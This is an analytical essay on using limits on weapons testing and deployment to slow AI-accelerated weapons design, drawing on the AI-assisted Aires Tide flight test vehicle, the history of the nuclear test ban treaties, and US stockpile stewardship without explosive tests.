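# Limits on weapons testing and deployment as a way to slow AI-accelerated weapons development

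## Why limit tests rather than design

Many of the best-known arms control agreements cap how many weapons a state may own or forbid their use in war. A development-stage limit restricts a weapon before any military unit has it, usually by forbidding or capping tests. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated such limits on nuclear explosions and missile flights during the Cold War. The idea has new relevance because AI tools shorten the time engineers need to design a weapon. One state can hardly see what another state's engineers do on their computers, let alone forbid it, but tests and deployment are usually easier to see.

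### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a small public example of this compressed development. It is a cone-shaped vehicle that carries instruments on test flights to record the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, announced it on 24 June 2026.

The fullest account of how the laboratories made the vehicle is *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an article for the defence site War on the Rocks by Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA. Williams wrote that engineers fed specifications for the vehicle and its payloads into a commercial AI model, which produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then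 repeatedly refined the remaining designs, and humans made the final selection.

The model's work in those rounds was fairly mundane. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia National Laboratories, explained that his team had connected the AI to the simulation tools its engineers already used. An engineer might want a structure that held the payload in a certain place without heating up in the atmosphere. The AI would run the simulations, compare the results and offer a choice of designs. Engineers used to set up those runs by hand, which took most of their time. SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", which is probably o3, the model that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported running on its classified supercomputer, Venado.

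A 3D printer then made the 11-foot body in less than six days, printing its seven pieces at once, nested inside one another, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

NNSA presents the vehicle as the first product of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, though by Sandia's dates work on Aires Tide had begun the month before. The mission is meant to connect the supercomputers, AI systems and instruments of 17 national laboratories in one platform. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and its national security work includes the nuclear stockpile. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission,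 Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, though Congress had yet to settle the 2027 budget.

NNSA (2026) claims that the laboratories developed Aires Tide 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing would have allowed. These are the agency's own figures, and its announcement doesn't break them down. According to Sandia, the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and would normally take about two years, which is nearer to five times faster. An industry team had also spent most of a year getting its model to run on Venado, which was running o3 before those five months began. Some of the saving came from printing rather than AI. KCNSC, the Kansas City campus that makes components for US warheads, says of another printed test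 body that manufacturers usually forge such parts, with long lead times, so a team with the same printer and no AI would also have saved some of those months.

More important, Aires Tide carries sensors where a warhead would carry plutonium and high explosive, so it is not a weapon. Sandia describes it as a concept demonstrator that is not for production. Williams writes that thermonuclear warheads take years to develop. The project is therefore decent evidence that AI and 3D printing can shorten work on the body of a flight vehicle, but very little evidence about warheads. But Williams wants the method to spread. He wants NNSA to devise weapons beyond those it has already planned, and to do so soon enough to affect adversaries' decisions.

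### The vehicle still had to fly

The laboratories designed the vehicle with one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but they still had to test it in wind tunnels and then in the air. In May 2026 they dropped two test vehicles, both smaller than the 11-foot version, from a hydrogen balloon at about 32,000 feet over Dugway Proving Ground, an army test range in the Utah desert. They recovered one. These were early, partial tests, since a fall from the height at which airliners cruise is far gentler than a warhead's return from space. They took place two months after the end of the five months that Sandia counts.

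The laboratories built Aires Tide partly to make testing cheaper, which suggests that testing will not stay as slow as ever while AI speeds up design. In the usual flight tests, the laboratories and the military launch close copies of a weapon, without the fissile material, from a missile or an aircraft. Each test vehicle costs $1–2 million, and the laboratories have to wait for a place in the armed services' crowded schedule. Williams, in War on the Rocks, called this a "process bottleneck" and estimated that vehicles developed in-house might cut the cost of a flight test tenfold. Sandia says that the method also lets engineers run flight tests more often.

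If money and range schedules are what limit testing today, AI and 3D printing will weaken that limit without any change in the rules. They would not weaken a legal cap on the number of flights in the same way. The cap might even become more restrictive, because a laboratory with thousands of candidate designs and cheap vehicles to fly them in would run out of permitted flights before it ran out of anything else.

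### The stages of a weapon's life

The Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Warhead Life Cycle Phases* divides an American warhead's life into seven phases, beginning with a concept study, a feasibility study and full-scale engineering development. Tech Briefs, an engineering publication, places prototype testing in that third phase, before production engineering and first production. Officials created this scheme to manage programmes. A simpler division into six stages is more useful for arms control: research, design, component tests, full-system tests, production and fielding.

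Design is the work on paper, on computers and in laboratories that determines what a weapon will be, before anyone tries a full prototype. A full-system test is a trial of a complete weapon or prototype under realistic conditions, such as a nuclear explosion or a missile flight. Fielding, or deployment, is putting a weapon into service with military units. By these definitions, Aires Tide has not had a full-system test, and the May drops were closer to component tests.

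| Stage | What another state can see | What a treaty could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Published papers and budgets, which seldom reveal a military purpose | Access to key materials and technology |
| Design | Laboratory buildings and large computers, but not the work inside them | Work on a named kind of weapon, with almost no way to check |
| Component tests | Outdoor engine stands and drop ranges; little of what happens indoors | Tests of named parts, if the parties can agree which parts belong only to the weapon |
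| Full-system tests | The ground shock of a nuclear explosion; a missile's hot exhaust, flight path and radio signals | All tests, tests above a set size, more than a set number a year, or particular manoeuvres in flight |
| Production | Factories and their traffic, though output is hard to count without inspectors | Making the weapon at all, or making more than an agreed number |
| Fielding | Silos, submarines, bombers and bases; small or mobile weapons can escape notice | Putting the weapon into service, or more than an agreed number of them |

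States have written rules for most of these stages. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an attempt to block access to the underlying technology. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. Other treaties permit production but cap the quantity.

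Although fielding is also visible, one reason to limit tests is that armies are reluctant to give up weapons they already have. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work CNAS summarises, found that weapons tend to be harder to regulate once states have built them into their military operations. Lamberth and Scharre similarly argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a ban may be easier to agree while no military yet depends on the weapon for its defence.

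Negotiators who act early have to guess what to prohibit. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas released from projectiles. In its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, Germany released the gas from canisters, which the wording allowed. A test limit can fail in the same way if it describes the wrong kind of test.

### The argument for limiting tests

The case for limiting tests rather than design rests on three claims. Other states cannot see design work, and much of it relies on civilian tools. Commanders will not rely on an untested weapon. Full-system tests are visible from abroad. If all three are true, a state can delay a rival's weapon without interfering with the rival's computers. The length of the delay depends on how much testing the weapon still needs.

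Aires Tide is good evidence for the claim about design. The model ran on classified computers with no connection to outside networks, and Williams stresses that only the US government can see what it produced. The tools are ordinary commercial products. The model came from a company that sells its models to the public, and SpaceX uses the same printing system to make rocket engines. A treaty banning these tools would therefore also ban many uses unrelated to weapons.

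Limits on design would be hard to verify through inspections. Lamberth and Scharre, writing about AI inside weapons, note that a state could update its software after inspectors leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile. A design file is just as easy to change or copy. Lamberth and Scharre also cite a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance might also expose weaknesses for its rival to exploit. The trade-off is especially severe for design work, because inspectors would have to examine the very information the state wants to keep secret.

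A rival approach is to restrict computing hardware. This might keep AI tools from a newcomer, but it looks like a poor way to slow a state that already owns a supercomputer like El Capitan. Hardware limits have some appeal for AI in general, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. But running a trained model takes far less computing power, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, and the nuclear powers' weapons laboratories would be among the last places to run short.

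Lamberth and Scharre also discuss the option of regulating what outsiders can observe, even when the real concern is something else. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because nobody could easily check which missiles were nuclear. Test limits work the same way, restricting launches or explosions to address concerns about new designs. A state can then check compliance with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which treaties call "national technical means". The SALT agreements on long-range missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on this kind of monitoring.

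The claim about commanders is less certain. NNSA's flight of Aires Tide is only weak evidence for it, because the project was meant to show that the laboratories could get a vehicle into the air quickly, which required a flight. And American laboratories already vouch for nuclear warheads using simulation instead of nuclear explosions. How much testing a commander insists on probably depends on the weapon and how much it differs from older, tested ones.

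Some tests are also harder to detect than others. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, but a balloon dropping a half-size cone over Utah produces very little that they can detect. If NNSA hadn't disclosed the May drops, other governments might well have missed them.

Even where all three claims hold, states still have to want the limit. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the historical record that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Williams argues that the American ability to field new nuclear weapons quickly discourages Russia and China from trying to gain an advantage with novel ones of their own. On that view, a test limit would remove a source of stability. His argument assumes that rivals will respond to American speed by giving up, but they could instead speed up their own programs.

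Each of these claims can be checked against past cases. The nuclear test ban treaties bear on visibility, because negotiators argued for decades over which explosions their instruments could detect. The warhead laboratories later continued their work without explosions, which is the strongest challenge to the idea that commanders need a test. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty raised the problem of how far back towards design a rule can reach before its parties disagree over what counts as development. Between 1968 and 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree a ban on testing missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Timing mattered most in that case, because a test ban does little once engineers have the results they need. Later missile treaties depended on each side's ability to follow the other's flight tests in detail. Where states have paused tests without a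 treaty, the open question is whether visibility alone can keep restraint mutual. The argument is weakest for drones, software and biological weapons, because their makers can often test them out of sight of satellites.

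## The nuclear test ban treaties, 1963 to 2026

Three treaties limit nuclear test explosions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned them everywhere except underground, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped their size, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 banned them all but has never entered into force. Until the early 1990s the limits did little to slow warhead design, because designers could still carry out the tests they needed.

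### 1963: tests move underground

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain accepted it but remained free to test underground. *Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotes a passage in which the treaty's drafters hoped to go further by ending the arms race and removing the incentive to produce and test new weapons.

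Public tallies of nuclear tests show no sign that moving tests underground held back American or Soviet weapons laboratories. The United States carried out about 25 tests a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 45 a year between 1964 and 1970, when all its tests were underground. The Soviet average fell slightly, from about 18 to about 16. These averages are rough, because the earlier period includes a pause of almost three years and a burst of testing in 1961 and 1962.

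Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the later treaties, gave figures in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that add up to 25 underground explosions of more than 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, 18 Soviet and seven American. A kiloton, the usual unit for a nuclear explosion's energy, or yield, equals a thousand tonnes of TNT. Each of those explosions was at least roughly ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By the early 1970s, according to Timerbaev, both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads, including those for multiple-warhead missiles.

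IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article for an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, credits protests against fallout with bringing about the treaty. Moving tests underground reduced fallout but didn't end it. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive (2013) show that underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across national borders. Timerbaev recalled that the two governments complained seriously to each other about these leaks, which broke the treaty's rules, but both kept testing.

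### 1974: a cap on size

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. Delegations in Moscow drafted it in about three weeks, leaving a blank space for the yield limit.

The 150-kiloton limit seems to have come from bargaining rather than a judgement about which warheads to prevent. Timerbaev was not present when the leaders agreed on it, but he recorded an account from a former deputy of Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state. The American military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, then had President Nixon propose 150 at the summit. The Soviet weapons agencies had wanted permission for one or two tests of more than 1,000 kilotons.

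The timing also suited the laboratories. If Timerbaev is right that the biggest warheads were essentially finished, the cap mostly prohibited tests that neither side needed. Nixon also ordered the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to plan a programme that would complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by 1 January 1976, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. The cap would take effect on 31 March 1976, according to a State Department cable, almost 21 months after the two leaders signed the treaty.

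The cap had some effect on later designs. A 1976 White House paper in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* noted that the cap ruled out testing any weapon, new or existing, beyond a fraction of a megaton. A laboratory that wanted a new megaton warhead would have had to test it at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. This would have made a radical new design at that size riskier, but designers could still try new ideas in smaller warheads.

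A numerical cap also led to arguments about measurement. Designers could not predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, according to the text that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) cited Soviet violations as a reason to distrust the treaty. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but they didn't bring the treaty into force until December 1990, after negotiating new verification rules.

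Peaceful explosions took much longer to settle, which shows that a civilian exemption can be harder to write than the military limit itself. The Soviet Union carried out 124 of these explosions between 1965 and 1988, some of them 80 to 140 kilotons, to stimulate oil and gas fields, dig canals and create underground storage. As Timerbaev acknowledged, nobody can distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a military one, so a state could have passed off weapons tests as engineering. In 1976, after a year and a half of negotiation, a companion treaty applied the same 150-kiloton cap to individual peaceful explosions and allowed foreign observers at the largest projects.

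### 1996: a ban on explosions but not on design

The CTBT closed both of these gaps. Under Article I, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban covers explosions of any size, for any purpose, anywhere. China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful explosions, but eventually agreed to drop this demand in return for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider them if every party there agrees.

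States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996 and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. North Korea carried out six of the later tests, and India and Pakistan carried out the rest in 1998. None of the three has signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

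The CTBT accounts for at most part of the fall in testing. The two largest testers had stopped under voluntary moratoria before negotiators finished the text, the Soviet Union after a last test in October 1990 and the United States after one in 1992. The end of the Cold War would probably have reduced testing even without a treaty. The CTBT may have made it more embarrassing to resume testing, and may have brought in France and China, which were still testing during the negotiations.

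The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* does not forbid a laboratory to design a new warhead. In the preamble, the parties credit an end to nuclear explosions with "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". Qualitative improvement means making weapons better or newer, rather than making more of them. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, hosted by FAS, treats this passage as a description of what the ban will achieve rather than a prohibition. On that reading, a state may develop new types of weapons and improve old ones, as long as it does so without an explosion.

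The commentary on Article I of the CTBT lists many permitted activities, including design, development, production, computer modelling, changes to existing weapons and flight tests of weapon components. The treaty would therefore not have restricted a project like Aires Tide at any stage.

Some negotiators wanted the treaty to ban preparations for a test as well, such as work at a test site. The others rejected this as unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also objected because it wanted to stay ready to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. States that could not agree to ban visible preparations were very unlikely to agree to ban calculations inside a laboratory.

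The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, did extend the rule to design. It bans development along with testing, production and possession. The treaty had 75 member states when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). None of them has nuclear weapons, and a wider ban is easy to agree on when the states that design warheads don't take part.

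### The dispute over "zero yield"

Negotiators deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined in the CTBT. Goldblat (1997) described the controversy that followed over hydronuclear experiments, which release a small amount of nuclear energy and can show designers how a warhead behaves in its first moments. Some delegations thought a ban should allow them. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), dates the breakthrough to 1995, when France and Britain withdrew a proposal to permit safety tests and the United States and France committed themselves to a "zero-yield" ban.

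That name is slightly misleading, because some permitted experiments release nuclear energy. The accepted dividing line is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments are legal because scientists compress nuclear material with explosives without starting such a reaction. A test that starts one breaks the rule, even if the explosion equals only a few kilograms of TNT. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban this way.

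The phrase "zero yield" appears nowhere in the treaty, so a government could claim to have signed something looser. The Arms Control Association argues that the negotiating record and President Clinton's proposal of August 1995 settle the meaning. This seems right as a matter of law, because a ban on "any" explosion leaves little room for a permitted size, and negotiators had openly discussed exceptions and dropped them.

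But a definition wouldn't have prevented the arguments that followed. The State Department has publicly questioned Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, and in February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The treaty organisation's sensors can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, but far below that size, outsiders struggle to tell a legal experiment from an illegal one.

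### Whether the ban limited new warheads

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) makes the usual claim that nuclear states cannot deploy new weapon models with full confidence unless they test them. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Governments keep warhead designs secret, and outsiders cannot count the designs that laboratories abandoned because they couldn't test them. The record also varies considerably from state to state.

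| State | Last acknowledged explosion | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Russia | 1990, as the Soviet Union | Signed and ratified; withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |
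| Israel | None | Signed, not ratified |

The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion in more than thirty years, but Williams's call for new weapons shows that this has not ended American interest in them. It is harder to say whether the ban has kept designers close to proven models, and the answer depends on how far simulation can replace testing.

Russia has kept a large arsenal without declared tests, and France and Britain have kept theirs since ratifying. This doesn't show how much Russia's designers changed their warheads, and it gives little evidence of what French and British designers would have tried with more tests.

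The American accusation against China is weak evidence about Chinese warheads. The United States alleged that China carried out a nuclear explosion in 2020 and prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. But Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, said that its data could not establish what caused the two very small seismic events its stations recorded on the day of the alleged explosion. If the accusation is true, China must have taken the risk of testing to get information it couldn't get from a computer, which would suggest that the ban does restrict its designers.

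The best evidence that weapons designers want explosive tests comes from the three states that tested openly after 1996. All three were still building up nuclear forces and had far less test data than the older powers. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, despite UN resolutions against it. Floyd told AP that any state trying to develop a nuclear weapon would need to test one. Israel may be a counterexample, since most experts believe it has nuclear weapons but it has never acknowledged a test. Even so, a test ban probably constrains a newcomer more than a state with a long record of explosions, provided the newcomer obeys it.

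### India's objection

During the negotiations, India objected that the established powers, with their data from past tests, could go on refining warheads by computer while everyone else accepted a permanent disadvantage. It wanted the treaty to ban such refinements too and to include a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The talks took place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which can adopt a treaty only by consensus, and India blocked the treaty there in August 1996 by withholding its agreement. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it in September by 158 votes to 3.

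Supporters reply that the rule is the same for everyone and that the established powers also gave something up, because they can no longer test a radically new design with an explosion. They can also point out that a ban on refinement would have been far harder to verify than a ban on test preparations, which negotiators had already rejected.

This is a good argument that the ban is the best one available, but it doesn't rebut India's description of it. The US commentary confirms that design and development remain legal. American opponents of renewed testing make much the same point. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) quotes experts who warned Defense News that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up in nuclear knowledge. If so, the present halt preserves an American lead. India's own tests in 1998 made its appeal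 for disarmament less convincing, but they also suggest that it thought explosions were very useful to a state that had conducted only one.

### Threats to resume testing

By November 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the CTBT is"). Tonga was the latest. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and it lacks ratification by nine of them: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Until then, the treaty organisation may run its sensors but cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site.

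In 2023, Russia's parliament voted unanimously to withdraw its 2000 ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adding Russia to the states that must still ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Russia said it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified, and promised not to test as long as the United States did not.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing US nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". His order was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it uses many methods. Some people feared a return to nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missiles, which the United States and its rivals already test.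 Later statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what he meant.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, responded that his country would resume tests only if the United States did so first. Such promises discourage either government from openly testing first, since that would release the other from its restraint. They are much less reassuring about tests that nobody can confirm. Trump justified his order by citing tests he believed other countries were conducting, but Russia and China deny conducting any. Suspicion of small secret explosions was enough to put the moratorium in doubt, even though no major power had openly tested for almost thirty years.

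Kimball said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that Washington was pressing Beijing for such visits. Visits that included test sites might ease suspicions like those that prompted Trump's order.

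There was little progress in November. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, called it "too optimistic" to rule out renewed tests and repeated that Russia would respond proportionately to one (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). Four days later, on 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no plans for arms control talks. That month, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were in Namibia rehearsing the inspections the treaty would allow. Floyd described the exercise to Chernenko in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states allow for a return to nuclear testing").

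## Designing nuclear warheads without explosions

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and began the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1994 to keep its warheads safe and reliable without exploding any. When India complained in 1996 that the established nuclear powers could keep refining warheads by computer, the United States had already spent two years building up the means to do so. Under the program, its laboratories have continued to vouch for the arsenal without explosive tests. This is the strongest challenge to the claim that commanders will not rely on a weapon without a full test. But the laboratories had conducted more than a thousand test explosions before they stopped, and most of the warheads they vouch for date from the testing years.

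### What replaced the explosions

Test explosions gave warhead designers limited information. George Miller, who was responsible for more than a dozen tests and became director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2006, explained in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that instruments could rarely record what happened inside a device. He wrote that designers could infer the yield and a few other broad features, but seldom learned why a weapon had worked. From the 1960s onwards, Livermore's simulations of its own tests seemed to violate the law of conservation of energy. Scientists explained the discrepancy only under the stewardship programme, with better theory, simulations and experiments.

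The programme still relies on the records of those tests, but it also runs new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Miller considers subcritical experiments on plutonium more useful than the tiny hydronuclear explosions that the United States tried during the 1958–1961 testing pause. He thinks those explosions cost far too much for the data they produced. If he is right, the United States loses little by keeping to the "zero-yield" rule. A state with poorer instruments might see more value in very small explosions.

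Other experiments use no plutonium, or only a sample of it. At Los Alamos, scientists use explosives to implode mock weapon parts made of a substitute metal while powerful X-ray machines take pictures. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes one such experiment that began in 2017 and took eight years to carry out. In September 2025 the laboratory also used a proton beam to film a plutonium sample in motion, which it had last done at that facility in 2007.

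Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses lasers to compress and heat small capsules of fusion fuel. In December 2022 it achieved ignition, the point at which the fuel's own reactions help keep it burning. Scientists use the facility to study materials at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, and they can take much better measurements there than in an underground test.

The programme combines all this in simulations. Its supercomputers are about ten million times more powerful than those of thirty years ago, according to Miller. Rob Neely, who heads weapon simulation at Livermore, told NPR that the El Capitan supercomputer can model a warhead from "button to boom" and called it "the new test facility" (Brumfiel, *As global tensions rise, so do fears of new nuclear testing*).

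Neely's description is slightly too generous, because simulations must be checked against real data. The laser shots and subcritical experiments each test part of the physics, and only the past nuclear tests show how all of it worked together. During the testing era, designers often had to adjust a simulation separately for each test, even within one family of warheads. Miller says today's simulations can match test results for whole categories of warhead, often with little adjustment, but no single approach can yet reproduce the entire test record.

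### How certification works without a test

Miller argues that experts have always certified warheads by judgement, weighing the results of test explosions alongside calculations and other experiments. The explosions weren't enough on their own, because the laboratories didn't test any design often enough to calculate its reliability statistically, and the devices they exploded usually differed from the weapons in service. He thinks certification still depends on expert judgement, now with better calculations and no new explosions.

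Scientists make that judgement partly by comparing margins with uncertainties. The margin is the gap between a weapon's estimated performance and the point at which it would fail, and the uncertainty is how far off the estimate might be. In an invented example, a warhead fails if some measurement falls below 100, and a simulation predicts 130, so the margin is 30. If the prediction could be wrong by 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty and the scientists can be fairly confident. If it could be wrong by 40, they need better data or a more forgiving design.

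Cold War designers often left little room for error. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* quotes Linton Brooks, a former head of NNSA, as saying that they had worked "very close to performance cliffs". Miller says the laboratories have since increased the margins wherever they needed to. According to Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, a typical standard is 90 percent confidence that the yield will fall within 10 percent of the specified figure.

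Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike, separately advise the president on whether the country needs a nuclear test. Their advice, which follows a review of the evidence by internal critics and teams from the rival design laboratory, has so far been that no test is needed.

Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, called this process "quasi-political" in a September 2025 paper and said that the laboratories had developed vested interests. Miller wrote a paper in reply. His view carries some weight because he changed his mind. In 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for tighter test limits. But he also helped create the programme he defends, and he says that most of its successes remain classified.

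Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust. Miller recommends a broad external review and notes that the last one was in 1999. In July 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reported that NNSA had blacked out an entire unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium.

### Maintaining, modifying and replacing warheads

Trust in certification without explosions should depend on which warhead is being certified. Miller considers such certification valid as long as a design stays close to ones the country has tested and has enough margin. These conditions are easy to meet for an old warhead in good repair and much harder to meet for a truly new one.

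**Maintaining a proven design** is the task on which experts come closest to agreement. The laboratories replace worn parts and rebuild the most sensitive ones as closely as possible to the original specifications. A 1987 Livermore report argued that exact copies were impossible because materials vary and suppliers go out of business, and Brooks later warned that small changes would accumulate. But plutonium aging, one of the main worries, has become less of a concern. NNSA had estimated that the plutonium in its warheads would last at least 45 to 60 years, and a 2006 study found that in most types it should last more than 100. The work can still be slow. Rebuilding and certifying the plutonium core of one warhead, the W88, took more than a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Questions Warhead Concept Plausibility*.

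**Modifying a design** is riskier, and the added risk depends on which part changes. The Congressional Research Service notes that changing some components would require a nuclear test, which is why engineers copied them carefully. Changes to other parts can be quick. NNSA finished the first B61-13, a variant of a long-serving bomb, in May 2025, less than two years after announcing it, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *NNSA Completes Critical B61-13 Bomb Components Ahead of Schedule*.

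Experts disagree most about **certifying a new design** without explosive testing. In the 2000s, the National Nuclear Security Administration proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it hoped would be easier to build and maintain. The agency argued that a new warhead with wider performance margins would make a return to testing less likely, because each repair to an old warhead would take it further from the version that was tested. Critics argued that an untested warhead would create pressure for a test.

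Congress asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to examine the plan. In 2007 the group concluded that "certification is not yet assured" and that nobody could yet quantify how well simulations predicted the effects of departures from a tested design. NNSA took this as encouragement. It said in a press release, which Arms Control Wonk (2007) quoted with some scorn, that with more experiments and peer review its approach could allow certification without an explosion. Congress cut off the money and the administration cancelled the project in its 2010 budget, so neither side's prediction was tested.

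The W93, a planned warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is a more cautious attempt. Los Alamos describes it as the first new nuclear weapon the United States has begun to develop in nearly 30 years. NNSA (2023) says it will base all the key nuclear components on deployed or previously tested designs and will need no nuclear test to certify them. Exchange Monitor (2024) reports that most of the new parts are outside those components, including the re-entry vehicle that carries the warhead down through the atmosphere.

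This is compatible with the view of many experts, cited in Physics Today's *Take your pick a new warhead or a new program of record*, that a warhead with new *nuclear* components would need an underground test. The choice of familiar components suggests that the halt in testing does restrict American designers, even if they can still produce a warhead they call new.

The W93 also can't yet show whether warheads can be designed without explosive tests. In *Full ahead for the W93*, Spivey (2025) expected it to reach submarines in the mid-2030s. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* that NNSA plans to start full engineering work in fiscal 2027 and has asked for $1.1 billion for that year. Liang also found hints of three further weapons in the budget documents. If any of those needs an unfamiliar nuclear design, it will be a harder test of the method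 than the W93.

Some laboratory leaders claim more for simulation than Miller does. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, wrote in a collection edited by Roberts (2025), *From Stewardship to Transformation*, that well-checked models allow confident predictions "even for configurations that have never been physically tested". She didn't say how much such a configuration could differ from tested ones, which is the key question. Miller says the programme is only beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones.

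Explosive tests used to let designers try ideas that they couldn't model. Miller recalls joining a team in 1974 that was working on the B77 bomb, whose design relied on new ideas beyond the reach of the available modeling tools. It did not perform as expected. He took over the team, which designed, built and successfully tested a completely different version in about four months. Designers who can't run such a test have good reason to avoid ideas that they can't model well.

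But the lack of explosions explains only part of today's slow pace. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, wrote in Roberts's collection that Cold War warheads took about three years on average to go from full engineering development to first production. Refurbishing an old one now takes 10 to 12 years. Mason and Miller largely blame a smaller, weaker production system and cautious procedures. If they are right, the United States could speed up considerably without explosive testing, and a test ban accounts for less of the delay than the dates alone suggest.

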